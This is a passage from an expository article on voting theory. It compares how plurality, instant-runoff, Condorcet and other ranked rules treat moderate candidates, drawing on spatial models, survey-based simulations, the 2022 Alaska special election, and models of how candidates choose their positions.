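| Michigan, 3 candidates | Ideal | 0.227 | 0.184 | 0.158 |
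| Michigan, 3 candidates | Fullest | 0.266 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| Michigan, 4 candidates | Ideal | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.134 |
| Michigan, 4 candidates | Fullest | 0.268 | 0.258 | 0.239 |
| All-state average, 3 candidates | Ideal | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.124 |
| All-state average, 3 candidates | Fullest | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.175 |
| All-state average, 4 candidates | Ideal | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.101 |
| All-state average, 4 candidates | Fullest | 0.203 | 0.183 | 0.173 |

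Plurality winners are the farthest from the median voter in every row. In the ideal model, adding a fourth candidate moves the plurality winner farther from the median and the Condorcet winner closer. A fourth random candidate makes it more likely that someone near the median is running. The Condorcet rule elects that person, but plurality often does not.

Plurality's disadvantage is much smaller in the fullest model, mainly because the other rules do worse there. With four candidates, plurality winners are on average 0.096 farther from the median than Condorcet winners in the ideal model, but only 0.030 farther in the fullest. Short ballots alone do not affect plurality, which counts only first choices, but they remove information that the other two rules use.

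Abstention affects plurality most in Michigan. With three candidates, it alone raises the winner's distance from 0.227 to 0.268, while misjudged positions alone raise it only to 0.235. This is probably because no candidate can attract voters from more than 0.14 away, so a centrist in the thinly populated middle of a two-peaked electorate can't make up for the lack of nearby voters, even when the rivals on both sides are far away.

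### How much depends on the middle voters

Plurality's results depend heavily on where the middle-of-the-road voters are placed. In the ideal model with three candidates, the plurality winner's average distance is 0.142 in the three-peaked version of Michigan, which leaves these voters in the centre, and 0.227 in the two-peaked version. Both versions use the same survey responses and differ only in how the researchers interpreted "middle of the road".

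If voters are spread uniformly along a line of the same length and three candidates are placed at random, the plurality winner is on average 0.170 from the centre, calculated from the exact density. This is between the all-state averages of 0.148 for three-peaked electorates and 0.180 for two-peaked ones, so the uniform model is a reasonable guide to these distances, at least in three-way races.

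Centrist bias is measured against a random candidate, who in these simulations is on average as far from the median as a random voter is. McCune and colleagues do not give this distance for Michigan, but it can't exceed the standard deviation of voters' positions, which is about 0.3 in the two-peaked version. Plurality winners are therefore at most about a quarter closer to the median than a random candidate in the ideal model with three candidates, and at most about one seventh closer in the fullest model. With uniform voters they are about a third closer (0.170 compared with 0.25), so plurality's centrist bias is weaker in the polarised Michigan electorate.

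In the fullest model, McCune and colleagues find to their surprise that, in Delaware, plurality was the most moderating of the five rules they tested. This did not hold in every version of the Delaware electorate. With four candidates and a two-peaked distribution of voters, the Borda count produced the winners closest to the median on average in 21 of the 51 electorates, IRV in one and Bucklin voting in the other 29. Bucklin voting adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, until a candidate has a majority.

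The Delaware result is less surprising than it sounds, because the differences between rules can be tiny in the fullest model. In the three-peaked version of Alaska with three candidates, the average distance is 0.087 for plurality, 0.087 for the Condorcet rule and 0.086 for IRV. A small change in the shape of an electorate could put any of the three rules first.

Both survey-based studies are also limited because they choose candidates at random from the voters. This makes the ratio of voters to candidates the same everywhere, so the simulations can't be used to study what happens when moderates are especially eager or reluctant to run. Relative to the field, plurality may elect more moderate winners than these simulations predict if real candidates are more polarised than voters, and more extreme winners if candidates crowd the centre.

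### More than one dimension

When positions lie on a line, a candidate can have rivals on only two sides. On a plane, rivals can be in any direction, but the candidate also has more room to keep away from them.

Mukherjee (2026), in *Electoral Systems Simulator*, places voters and candidates on a square with one economic axis and one social axis. He replaces the median voter with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. In his polarised electorate, 55% of voters cluster around one point and 45% around another, and five candidates run, including one between the clusters. Plurality, IRV and a two-round runoff all elect the candidate at the middle of the larger cluster, 0.232 from the geometric median. The best of the standard rules produces an outcome only 0.028 away.

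Plurality does better in some other electorates. In one with a dominant party, its winner is about 0.096 from the geometric median, roughly as far as the Condorcet rule's winner. Mukherjee repeats each simulation 200 times with newly drawn voters and finds the same ranking of rules each time, so the result doesn't depend on the sample of voters. But he chooses the candidates' positions by hand and keeps them fixed, so the ranking might not hold for other candidates.

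Merrill's simulations are better evidence on the effect of the number of dimensions, because they vary it and draw new candidates for each election. In the figures that Accurate Democracy reprints, plurality elected the Condorcet winner more often with four issues than with two in every comparison, by 7 to 20 percentage points. Making the candidates half as spread out as the voters had a larger effect, lowering plurality's Condorcet efficiency by 34 to 39 points, whatever the number of issues and whether or not voters' views on them were correlated.

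## Rules that do restrain extreme candidates, and where they fail

Ranked ballots record preferences that plurality ballots leave out. When voters and candidates are placed on a line, some ranked voting rules guarantee a fairly moderate winner whenever a moderate runs. Comparing these rules with plurality shows which part of the count lets extreme candidates win.

### Condorcet rules

On a line, a Condorcet rule (one that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one) always elects the candidate nearest the median voter. The median alone is therefore an exclusion zone for any distribution of opinion.

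With symmetric voters, every interval centred on 1/2 is also a zone, and Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) prove that there are no others. A zone that contains a point *x* must contain every point nearer the centre, because a candidate there beats one at *x*. It must also contain the mirror image of *x*, because candidates at those two points tie and the guarantee has to hold whoever wins the tie-break.

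The Coombs rule gives the same protection without comparing candidates in pairs. It works like IRV, but eliminates the candidate with the most last places instead of the one with the fewest first places. Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote*, suggested that IRV's supporters consider it. On a line, only the leftmost and rightmost remaining candidates get any last places, so the Condorcet winner is safe while it has rivals on both sides. If the Condorcet winner is the leftmost, a majority still prefer it to the rightmost candidate, so they rank the rightmost last and that candidate is eliminated.

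### The exclusion zone of IRV

IRV uses only first places at each stage, but Tomlinson and colleagues prove in a 2023 paper that it too has an exclusion zone. If voters are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 and at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, IRV elects someone from that interval, however many others run and wherever they stand.

IRV eliminates candidates one at a time. If it removes everyone outside the interval while two or more candidates remain inside, the winner comes from inside. Otherwise, at some point exactly one candidate, X, remains in the interval with rivals outside it.

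Suppose the remaining rivals are all on one side of X, say the right. They stand beyond 5/6 and X stands at 1/6 or above, so the midpoint between X and the nearest rival is beyond 1/2, and X wins with a majority.

Suppose instead that X has rivals on both sides, the nearest at *l* and *r*. By the share formula, X gets

(*r* − *l*)/2 > (5/6 − 1/6)/2 = 1/3.

At least three candidates remain, so the lowest share is at most 1/3, and somebody other than X drops out. The same argument applies at each later count until X has rivals on at most one side and wins with a majority.

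The proof relies on the same formula that works against moderates under plurality rule. A flanked moderate may get very few votes when several moderates run, but each time IRV eliminates one, that candidate's voters go to the neighbouring candidates, and the last remaining moderate always has more than a third of the vote. That share is often too small to win a plurality election, but it prevents elimination under IRV while three or more candidates are left.

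In the earlier field with candidates at 0.05, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.95, plurality rule elects the candidate at 0.05. IRV instead begins by eliminating the candidate at 0.55, who has 22.5% of the vote. Of that, 20 points go to the candidate at 0.5, who then has 45% and wins no matter which of the other two is eliminated next.

The guarantee fails for any smaller interval centred on 1/2. If candidates stand at *c*, 1/2 and 1 − *c*, with *c* slightly above 1/6, the centre candidate gets 1/2 − *c* of the first-choice votes, which is less than a third, and each of the others gets 1/4 + *c*/2, which is more than a third. The centre candidate is eliminated first, so the winner stands at *c* or 1 − *c*. With candidates at 0.21, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the first count is 35.5%, 29.5% and 35%, and the candidate at 0.21 wins the final with 50.5%.

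The zone covers two thirds of the line, so the guarantee rules out winners only in the outer sixth on each side. When nobody stands in the zone, IRV elects the candidate nearest the centre, because the proof also works for any wider interval centred on 1/2. An extreme candidate can therefore win only if every candidate is extreme. IRV thus has a moderating effect both as a guarantee and as a tendency.

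Within the zone, though, the most central candidate often loses under IRV. The exact three-candidate density that Tomlinson and colleagues derive implies that a candidate at 1/2 facing two random rivals wins two-thirds of the time under IRV, compared with 58% under plurality and 100% under a Condorcet rule. IRV is much better than plurality at keeping out candidates near the edges, but only a little better at electing one at the exact centre.

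### Polarised electorates

The bound of one third depends on how the voters are distributed. Tomlinson and colleagues extend the proof to any electorate that is symmetric about 1/2. The interval from *c* to 1 − *c* is a zone if a lone candidate anywhere inside it would get more than a third of the vote against rivals at its two ends.

If voters are denser towards the centre, any central interval that leaves at most a sixth of them outside on each side is a zone. In the moderate electorate used earlier (the Beta distribution with *α* = 2), the smallest such interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.74, so IRV protects moderates more than it does with uniform voters.

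If voters thin out towards the centre, the zone has to widen, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose each outer quarter of the line holds 30% of voters and the middle half holds the other 40%, with voters spread evenly within each section. Tomlinson and colleagues' formula then gives an interval from 1/12 to 11/12, so the part of the line that IRV is certain to exclude is half as large as with uniform voters.

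The guarantee disappears when a third of the voters stand to the left of 1/4 and, by symmetry, another third stand to the right of 3/4. Suppose one candidate stands at 1/2 and two rivals stand at the ends of the line. The centre candidate gets the votes of everyone between 1/4 and 3/4. If these voters make up less than a third of the electorate, the centre candidate drops out first, even though the rivals are as far away as possible. The polarised electorate with *α* = 1/2 in the earlier table is exactly at this threshold.

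Beyond the threshold the effect reverses, and IRV can guarantee that the most central candidates lose. Suppose each outer quarter holds 40% of the voters. If at least one candidate stands to the left of 5/12 and at least one to the right of 7/12, IRV can't elect anybody between those points. The last remaining candidate left of 5/12 gets every voter from 0 to the midpoint with the next candidate, which is more than a third of the electorate. The same is true of the last remaining candidate right of 7/12. Neither can come last while three or more candidates remain, so the two meet in the final.

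Whether polarisation helps or hurts a median candidate also depends on which voters move outwards. In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, Atkinson and Ganz (2023) fix one candidate at the median and draw one partisan candidate at random from the voters on each side. On the line from 0 to 1, voters beyond 3/4 prefer the right-hand partisan to the median candidate wherever that partisan stands. If those voters become more extreme, the median candidate loses no votes and tends to gain some, because the partisan is now likely to stand farther out. If voters near the centre move outwards past 3/4, the median candidate loses them.

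Atkinson and Ganz also consider an electorate in which only the right polarises. The median candidate then gets fewer votes from the right and is eliminated more often. In the final round, the left-wing candidate is usually closer to the median and wins. Polarisation on one side therefore moves the average IRV winner towards the other side.

### When IRV elects somebody more extreme than plurality does

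With few candidates, IRV does at least as well as plurality at electing moderates, though protecting moderates from candidates at the edges would not by itself guarantee this in every election. Grofman and Feld proved that with single-peaked preferences and at most four candidates, IRV elects the median voter's favourite whenever plurality does. For symmetrically distributed voters who prefer closer candidates, Tomlinson and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with at most four candidates and no ties, the IRV winner is never farther from the centre than the plurality winner.

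With three candidates, IRV cannot elect someone more extreme than the plurality winner. Suppose it did, and call the plurality winner P and the IRV winner I. P has the most first places, so P can't be eliminated first, and I isn't eliminated because I wins. The final round is therefore between P and I. P wins that round because P is nearer the centre, which contradicts the assumption that I wins.

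With four candidates, for I to win, P must drop out second, before meeting I in the final. Let E be the first to drop out and F the fourth candidate. E's votes must put both I and F above P, so E stands directly between I and F, and P is to one side of all three. If P's neighbour is I, then P is an outermost candidate but is nearer the centre than I, so P has a majority and wins. If P's neighbour is F, then F stands between P and I and must be nearer the centre than I, so I loses the final to F. Both cases contradict the assumption that I wins.

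The result can fail with five candidates. Tomlinson and colleagues place them near 0 and at 1/5, 1/2, 4/5 and 1. With the first at 0.01, the count is as follows.

| Position | First count | After the candidate at 1 drops out | After the candidate at 0.01 drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.5% | 10.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 10% | – | – |

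Plurality rule elects the candidate at the exact centre with 30% of the vote. IRV eliminates the two candidates at the edges and transfers their votes to the candidates at 0.2 and 0.8, who both overtake the centre candidate and tie in the final round. Moving the candidate at 0.2 to 0.21 would break the tie without changing the order of elimination. Either way, the winner is about 0.3 from the centre.

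This happens because transfers undo vote splitting wherever it occurs. The centre candidate leads the first count here only because the rivals on each side are splitting the vote with someone more extreme, just as C won earlier when E split D's vote. IRV reunites those votes, but the winner must still come from the zone between 1/6 and 5/6.

### More than one dimension

The IRV guarantee does not hold in two or more dimensions. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) prove that when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle or a higher-dimensional box, IRV has no exclusion zone except the whole space. This holds for both straight-line distance and city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each issue.

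On a square, a candidate at the centre can be eliminated first. This happens when four other candidates stand directly left, right, above and below, each 0.44 from the centre and 0.06 from an edge. The voters nearest the centre candidate fill a smaller square with sides of 0.44, which holds 19.4% of the electorate, while the other four candidates get 20.2% each. On a line, the centre candidate would get 44% against rivals at 0.06 and 0.94.

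Any zone must include the centre, because the centre wins every two-way race. A candidate 0.06 from an edge can win an election in which another candidate stands at the centre, so any zone must include the winner's position too. The proof continues with a series of elections in which each winner loses the next, until a candidate at a corner wins. A corner loses to every other position in a two-way race, or at best ties with another corner, so a zone that includes a corner must include every position.

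When voters are spread uniformly over a box, a candidate at the exact centre beats every rival head-to-head, so a Condorcet rule elects that candidate. But most electorates on a plane have no position that beats every other.

IRV can have a zone in a less regular space, but the zone need not be central. Tomlinson and colleagues construct an electorate with two blocs at opposite ends of a long, narrow strip, using city-block distance. The larger bloc has about 61% of the voters, and all of them are closer to any candidate outside the smaller bloc's end than to any candidate from it. IRV therefore never elects a candidate from the smaller bloc's end if anyone from outside that end runs. This protects the majority more than it protects moderates.

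McCune and Wilson point out that, whatever the number of dimensions, IRV never elects a Condorcet loser, apart from ties, because the winner must beat another candidate in the final round. Plurality rule can elect one, such as D in the field of four. IRV can still elect candidates who are weak in other ways. In some of McCune and Wilson's simulations of three-way races, it elected the candidate with the largest total distance from voters more than 20% of the time, though most of their figures for weak winners were below 5% and the high ones came from extremely polarised electorates.

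### Alaska, August 2022

Centre squeeze has occurred in real IRV elections. In August 2022 Alaska used IRV for the first time, in a special election for its only seat in the US House of Representatives. A fourth finalist withdrew, leaving Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin, who stood to Begich's right.

Peltola had 40.2% of first choices, Palin 31.3% and Begich 28.5%, so Begich was eliminated. Of Begich's 53,810 voters, 27,053 had ranked Palin next, 15,467 Peltola, and 11,290 nobody else. Peltola won the final count. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used the published ballot records to calculate the results of all three two-way contests.

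| Contest | Votes | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 61.4% |
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 52.5% |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 51.5% |

Begich was the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser. Begich's win over Peltola is less decisive than his win over Palin, because 21,272 people voted only for Palin and so expressed no preference between the other two. Against Peltola, Begich had the support of 47% of all voters, and a clear majority only of those who ranked one of the two above the other.

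A one-dimensional spatial model fits these voters well. If Begich stands between Palin and Peltola, no voter should rank Begich last. Foley and Maskin (2025), who favour Condorcet rules, note that only about 2% of ballots ranked Palin first and Peltola second, and 2.5% ranked Peltola first and Palin second. The model would therefore have predicted the squeeze from the order of the candidates and their first-choice votes.

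Plurality rule would also have failed to elect the moderate, Begich, who had the fewest first choices. Clelland notes that Peltola would have won if every voter had named only a favourite. This assumes the same candidates and sincere votes. Under party primaries, though, only one of the two Republicans would normally have reached the general election, and the ballots suggest that Begich would have beaten Peltola but Palin would not have.

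Under IRV, people can get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Begich finished 5,163 votes behind Palin. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* shows that if 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have won. By voting, they helped to elect Peltola, their last choice. This cannot happen under plurality, because a vote for a losing candidate does not change any other candidate's total.

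The Alaska result was unusual. The same article identifies only one other American IRV election that had a Condorcet winner but did not elect them, the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) calls such outcomes exceptionally rare.

### Is IRV moderating or too weak?

Tomlinson and colleagues call IRV moderating, but Atkinson and colleagues argue that it is a poor remedy for polarisation, partly on the evidence of Alaska's 2022 elections. They found that IRV eliminated candidates in the middle in those elections, and that the most representative candidate lost in one race out of three (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2024).

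Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Tomlinson and colleagues compare IRV with plurality, while the simulations in the other study, which Foley summarises on Election Law Blog, compare IRV with a Condorcet rule and include no plurality elections. Both findings can be true, and both are when voters are spread uniformly along a line, because IRV's smallest exclusion zone is then smaller than plurality's and larger than a Condorcet rule's.

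In the survey-based simulations by McCune and colleagues, the three rules have the same order on average when every voter ranks all the candidates and knows their positions.

Atkinson and Ganz accept that IRV does at least as well as plurality with the same three candidates. But they expect plurality to produce two-candidate races, because voters don't want to waste votes on a third candidate, so they compare a plurality race between two partisans with an IRV race that adds a candidate at the median. In their model, IRV can't do worse, because the median candidate either wins or is eliminated, leaving the same two partisans in the final. When voters are not very polarised, IRV's winners are on average much closer to the median than plurality's. As the two camps move apart, the median candidate survives the first count less often, and the gain eventually disappears.

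The dispute is also about how much first-choice support a winner needs. Foley and Maskin give an example in which 45% of voters prefer Red, 30% Blue and 25% Purple, and everyone else ranks Purple second. Purple would beat Red with 55% and Blue with 70%, but plurality and IRV both elect Red. They conclude that both rules defeat the will of the majority. Someone who thinks a winner should have substantial first-choice support may reply that Purple had the fewest first choices. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* makes a similar point, that electing Begich would have drawn protests from Peltola's supporters, since she had the most first choices and also won under IRV.

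Condorcet rules also lose some of their advantage when voters don't rank everyone. In Alaska, 30% of voters ranked only one candidate. McCune and colleagues find that short ballots do more than abstention or mistakes about where candidates stand to make the results of IRV and Condorcet rules similar, mainly because short ballots make it much harder for a candidate near the median to win under a Condorcet rule. In their two-peaked model of Michigan with four candidates, the difference nearly disappears when voters leave distant candidates off their ballots.

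## When candidates choose their positions

The comparisons so far hold candidates' positions fixed. But candidates can change positions, and one with rivals close on both sides has good reason to. When only two run, both end up at the median. This result accounts for much of plurality rule's reputation for favouring moderates. With more candidates, the outcome depends on what the candidates want, whether new ones can enter, and how they choose their positions.

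### Two candidates meet at the median

Osborne gives a short proof. Suppose each candidate prefers winning to tying and tying to losing. A candidate can always tie by taking the rival's position, so neither will settle for a losing one. If they tie anywhere other than together at the median, either one can win outright by moving to the median. The only Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which nobody can do better by moving alone, therefore has both candidates at the median.

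The proof assumes that everyone votes, that the candidates know where the median voter is, and that they care only about winning. The result still holds if the candidates choose positions one after the other, or if they care only about policy and the median lies between their favourite policies. In the second case, a candidate who would otherwise lose does better by moving to the median and winning with a tolerable policy.

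However, if candidates care about policy and are unsure where the median voter is, they never choose the same position, because each will give up some chance of winning for a policy they like better. If voting takes time or effort, and voters' dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from the winner, both candidates converge on the mean of the voters' positions instead of the median. In the lopsided electorate described earlier, with half the voters between 0 and 0.2, the median is at 0.2 and the mean at 0.35.

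The arrangement is also vulnerable to a third candidate. If voters are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 and two candidates stand at 1/2, a third at 0.49 wins with 49.5% of the vote, because the other two split the remaining 50.5%.

### Three or more candidates who want votes

The economists Curtis Eaton and Richard Lipsey published the classic analysis of larger fields in 1975. Their model is about shops that maximise their number of customers, which is equivalent to candidates maximising their share of the vote. Voters are uniformly distributed, and candidates at the same position split its votes equally.

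Most cases follow from two facts. First, the leftmost and rightmost positions in an equilibrium must each hold at least two candidates, because a candidate standing alone at either end would gain votes by moving inwards. Second, no position can hold three or more candidates. Each would get at most a third of the votes they share, and any one of them could get at least nearly half of those votes by moving slightly towards the side with more of the voters.

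Three candidates cannot meet both requirements, so they have no equilibrium. The outer two move towards the middle one, who then jumps to the outside, and the process repeats.

Four candidates can do it only by forming two pairs, at *a* on the left and *b* on the right. Either member of a pair could step slightly to one side and take all the pair's voters there, so each pair must have equally many voters on its two sides. This requires

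*a* = (*b* − *a*)/2 = 1 − *b*,

which gives *a* = 1/4 and *b* = 3/4. Each candidate then gets 25% of the vote. A candidate who jumps between the pairs gets half the distance from 1/4 to 3/4, which is again 25%, and one who moves further out gets less.

All four tie, so the winner stands at 1/4 or 3/4, which is as far from the centre as a candidate placed at random on the line would be on average. This equilibrium also relies on voters being spread evenly. If voters are normally distributed, the pairs would have to stand at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and a candidate who moved from either position to the centre would raise their vote share from 25% to 26.4%.

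With five candidates, the equilibrium has two at 1/6, two at 5/6 and one at 1/2. The candidate at the centre wins with a third of the vote, and each of the others gets a sixth.

### Why votes and winning are different aims

Four candidates accept certain defeat here only because they care about their share of the vote and not about who wins.

In an example from Ronayne (2016), *Extreme Idealism and Equilibrium in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Political Competition*, candidates at 0, 0.5 and 0.8 get 25%, 40% and 35% of the vote, so the middle one wins. If that candidate moves to 0.2, the shares become 10%, 40% and 50%, and the middle candidate loses with the same 40%. A candidate who cares only about vote share is indifferent between 0.5 and 0.2.

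In the five-candidate equilibrium, one of the losers at 1/6 would move to 1/3 if they cared about the margin. They would still get a sixth of the vote, but the candidate left at 1/6 and the one at the centre would then have 25% each, so the mover would be about 8 points behind the leaders instead of 17.

Seeking votes and seeking to win also lead to different behaviour when candidates choose their positions at random. Three vote-seeking candidates are in equilibrium when each picks a position uniformly between 1/4 and 3/4. Half the time, a candidate at 1/2 has both rivals on the same side and averages 54% of the vote. The other half, the rivals are on opposite sides and the candidate averages 12.5%. The overall average is a third, the same as for a candidate at 1/4. But the candidate at 1/2 wins half the time and the one at 1/4 only one time in six, so candidates who wanted to win would move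 towards the centre, and the equilibrium would break down.

The political scientist Gary Cox analysed candidates who want the largest margin over their strongest rival. Tomlinson and colleagues, in their study of candidates who copy earlier winners, report his 1987 result for uniform voters and three or more candidates. There is no equilibrium without random choices when the number of candidates is odd, and exactly one when it is an even number *k*, with two candidates at each of 1/*k*, 3/*k* and so on up to (*k* − 1)/*k*. Four candidates therefore stand at 1/4 and 3/4 again, and six stand at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

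Most electorates don't allow even this. Osborne proved in 1993 that if three or more potential candidates would rather stay out than run and lose, there is no equilibrium without random choices for almost any distribution of voters. Everyone who runs must tie, since a loser would have stayed out. By arguments like those above, exactly two candidates must share the leftmost position, and exactly two the rightmost. The candidates' equal vote shares then determine the other positions one by one, from left to right. For almost every electorate, equal shares allow only one candidate at each of these positions, including the rightmost, which needs two. Uniformly distributed voters are one of the rare exceptions.

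Ronayne finds that an equilibrium can return, with a moderate winner, if two more extreme candidates refuse to move. When voters are normally distributed and these two idealists stand at the 20th and 85th percentiles, exactly one candidate who wants to win enters, at the 46th percentile, and wins with 36% of the vote to the idealists' 32% each. One such candidate also enters and wins for almost any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of voters, as long as the idealists are neither so moderate that they leave too little room for one entrant nor so extreme that they leave room for two.

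The equilibria also depend on an apparently minor assumption about candidates who share a position. Cox assumes that they split its votes equally. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that one of them, chosen at random, gets all the position's votes from the left and another gets all those from the right, as if they were standing very slightly apart. It is then an equilibrium for all the candidates to stand at 1/2, however many there are, because anyone who moves away gets less than half the vote and loses to the candidate who gets all the votes on the other side. Both assumptions are reasonable, so it is hard to put much weight on either prediction.

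### Rules that pull candidates in and rules that push them out

In *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems*, Cox (1990) asks how far the median voter result extends to other voting rules. Centripetal incentives pull candidates towards the centre, and centrifugal incentives push them away.

Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, explains Cox's distinction in terms of what a candidate gains by rising in a voter's ranking. Under plurality rule, a candidate gains a vote only by moving from second place to first. Myerson calls such rules best-rewarding, and they encourage candidates to become the favourite of a particular group. Under the opposite type, worst-punishing rules, a candidate gains mainly by escaping last place. If each voter votes against a single candidate, for example, only last place matters, so candidates are safest when they resemble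 everybody else.

Cox's threshold measures the difference using two policies, Left and Right. Suppose all *K* candidates support Right, and one considers switching to Left. The threshold is the largest share of voters who can prefer Left without making the switch worthwhile.

The points on each ballot can be scaled so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0. If a share *Q* of voters prefer Left, the candidate who switches gets 1 point from every Left voter and 0 from every Right voter, an average of *Q* points per voter. Because voters treat the other candidates alike, the one who switches wins only by scoring above the average of all *K* candidates. The threshold for *Q* is therefore the average number of points a ballot gives per candidate.

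| Rule | Threshold | With 3 candidates | With 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/*K* | 33% | 20% |
| Borda count | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| One vote against | (*K* − 1)/*K* | 67% | 80% |

In a plurality election with two candidates, the winner needs more than half the vote, so a candidate can't win by appealing to a minority. With four candidates, just over a quarter can be enough. If 30% of voters prefer Left, a lone Left candidate beats three Right candidates who split the remaining votes and get about 23% each. This vote splitting gives candidates who want to win a reason to take minority positions, and the reason gets stronger as the field grows.

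A strong incentive for candidates to agree can also be harmful. When voters can only vote against a candidate, all five candidates may ignore a policy that 75% of voters prefer. If one candidate adopted it, the remaining 25% would all vote against that candidate, while the 75% would split their votes among the other four. The Borda count balances the incentives to agree and to differ.

Myerson's calculation assumes that voters consider every candidate a serious contender. If voters abandon candidates who seem unlikely to win, the effective number of candidates falls and the threshold rises.

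### The threat of a new candidate

A third candidate can easily beat two candidates at the median, so two candidates who expect a third to enter may prefer to take different positions. In Thomas Palfrey's 1984 model of this situation, two established parties choose positions first, and a third party then chooses its own. All three want as many votes as possible.

With voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, the established parties stand at 1/4 and 3/4 and the newcomer at 1/2. The newcomer gets 25% and the others 37.5% each. If the left party moved in to 0.3 to gain votes, the newcomer would do best just to its left, and the left party would get about 22.5%. The risk of a newcomer entering on their outer side keeps both parties away from the centre.

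Osborne shows how much this depends on the parties' aims. If they want the largest margin instead, the established parties stand at 0.3 and 0.7, with the newcomer still at 1/2. If all three care only about winning and may stay out, then in one equilibrium an established party and the newcomer stand at the median and the other established party does not run. If each of the three may also enter at any time, only one ever does, because a second entrant would let the third enter and win.

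In Osborne and Slivinski's *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates* (1996), any citizen can run for office at a cost *c*, rather than only a fixed set of politicians. The winner gets a benefit *b* from holding office and carries out their own favourite policy, since nobody can credibly promise anything else. Citizens also care how far the winner's policy is from their own favourite.

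If *b* is at most 2*c*, one candidate may run unopposed. When two run, they must stand at equal distances on either side of the median and tie, because otherwise the sure loser would drop out to save the cost of running. They can't stand at the same point, since a third citizen would then enter nearby and win. If *b* is less than 2*c*, they also can't be too close together, because each would rather drop out and let the other win.

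They also can't be too far apart. Suppose voters are spread uniformly and the two candidates stand *ε* from the centre on opposite sides. By the share formula, a newcomer at 1/2 gets *ε* of the vote and each rival gets (1 − *ε*)/2, so the newcomer wins only if *ε* is more than 1/3. The pair can stand as far apart as 1/6 and 5/6. At 0.2 and 0.8, for example, a newcomer at the centre gets 30% and loses to two rivals with 35% each.

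A newcomer who stands right of centre takes more votes from the right-hand candidate than from the left-hand one, and the left-hand candidate, whom the newcomer likes less, wins. So no one else runs, and voters must choose between two fairly extreme candidates even though most would prefer someone in the middle to either one.

This shows that plurality rule can discourage moderates from running as well as defeat them. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that candidates can't change their policies. If the candidate at 0.2 could credibly move to 0.21, they would win outright, and the candidates would start competing to move towards the median again.

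IRV gives candidates less room to stand apart than plurality rule does. In *Politics Transformed?*, Buisseret and Prato (2022) summarise earlier models in which two separated candidates face the threat of a centrist newcomer. Under IRV, the newcomer need only avoid coming last in the first count. If voters are spread uniformly, a newcomer can win once the pair stand outside 1/4 and 3/4. For example, against candidates at 0.2 and 0.8, a newcomer at 0.75 gets 30% of the vote, the left candidate 47.5% and the right candidate 22.5%. The left candidate would win under plurality rule, but IRV eliminates the right candidate and the newcomer wins the final with 52.5%.

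Osborne and Slivinski also find that three candidates can be in equilibrium with the middle one certain to lose, if holding office is worth at least four times the cost of running. The other two tie, and the middle candidate runs because the one he or she likes less would otherwise be certain to win. Osborne and Slivinski suggest that Ross Perot may have reasoned this way in the 1992 US presidential election.

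Besley and Coate (1997), in *An economic model of representative democracy*, independently developed a similar theory, in which voters choose among citizens who run for office. It also applies when policy has several dimensions. When policy has only one dimension, it too allows two opposing candidates who split the vote equally.

### Candidates who copy past winners

These models assume that candidates calculate what every rival would do. Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) instead assume that candidates copy what has worked before. In their model, each generation has a very large number of elections, all with *k* candidates and uniformly distributed voters. In the first generation, candidates' positions come from a distribution that is symmetric about 1/2, and no two candidates share a position. In each later generation, every candidate copies the position of a randomly chosen winner from the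 previous generation.

If *f* is the density of candidates at a point in one generation, then the density there in the next generation is

*k* × (the chance that a candidate standing there wins) × *f*.

Positions that win more often than the average rate of 1/*k* become more common, and the others become rarer. Biologists use the same kind of equation, called replicator dynamics, to describe how successful traits spread.

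With two candidates, the winner is outside any given central interval only if both candidates are, so the proportion of candidates outside it is squared in every generation. If positions are uniform at first, 80% of candidates are outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. This falls to 64% after one generation and to below 0.1% after five.

With three or four candidates, positions also converge on the centre, provided some candidates initially stand arbitrarily close to it. With three, the bound given earlier on the winner's position means that the proportion of candidates outside any central interval shrinks by at least a constant factor each generation. If positions start out uniform, the proportion outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 falls by at least 9% per generation. With four, the guaranteed fall is only about 0.015%. The falls are faster in simulations, but convergence with four candidates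 is still slow.

With five or more candidates, the candidates' positions do not converge on the centre. If they did, almost every candidate would eventually stand between 1/4 and 3/4, where only the leftmost or rightmost can win. With at least five candidates, those two are usually on opposite sides of the centre and farther from it than the average candidate, so copying the winners would spread the candidates out again.

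### Why the change comes between four and five

The factor given earlier for the centre of the line explains the change. When every candidate stands strictly between 1/4 and 3/4, a candidate at 1/2 wins only if all the rivals are on the same side, so the density of winners at 1/2 is *k*(1/2)^(*k* − 2) times the density of candidates there. If the starting generation lies within this interval, so do its winners, and the same factor applies in every later generation.

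| Candidates | Factor per generation | Density at the centre after ten generations, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 58 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 0.00005 |

In a larger field, more candidates could be the one at the centre, but that candidate is less likely to have every rival on the same side. The second effect grows faster and outweighs the first when there are five or more candidates.

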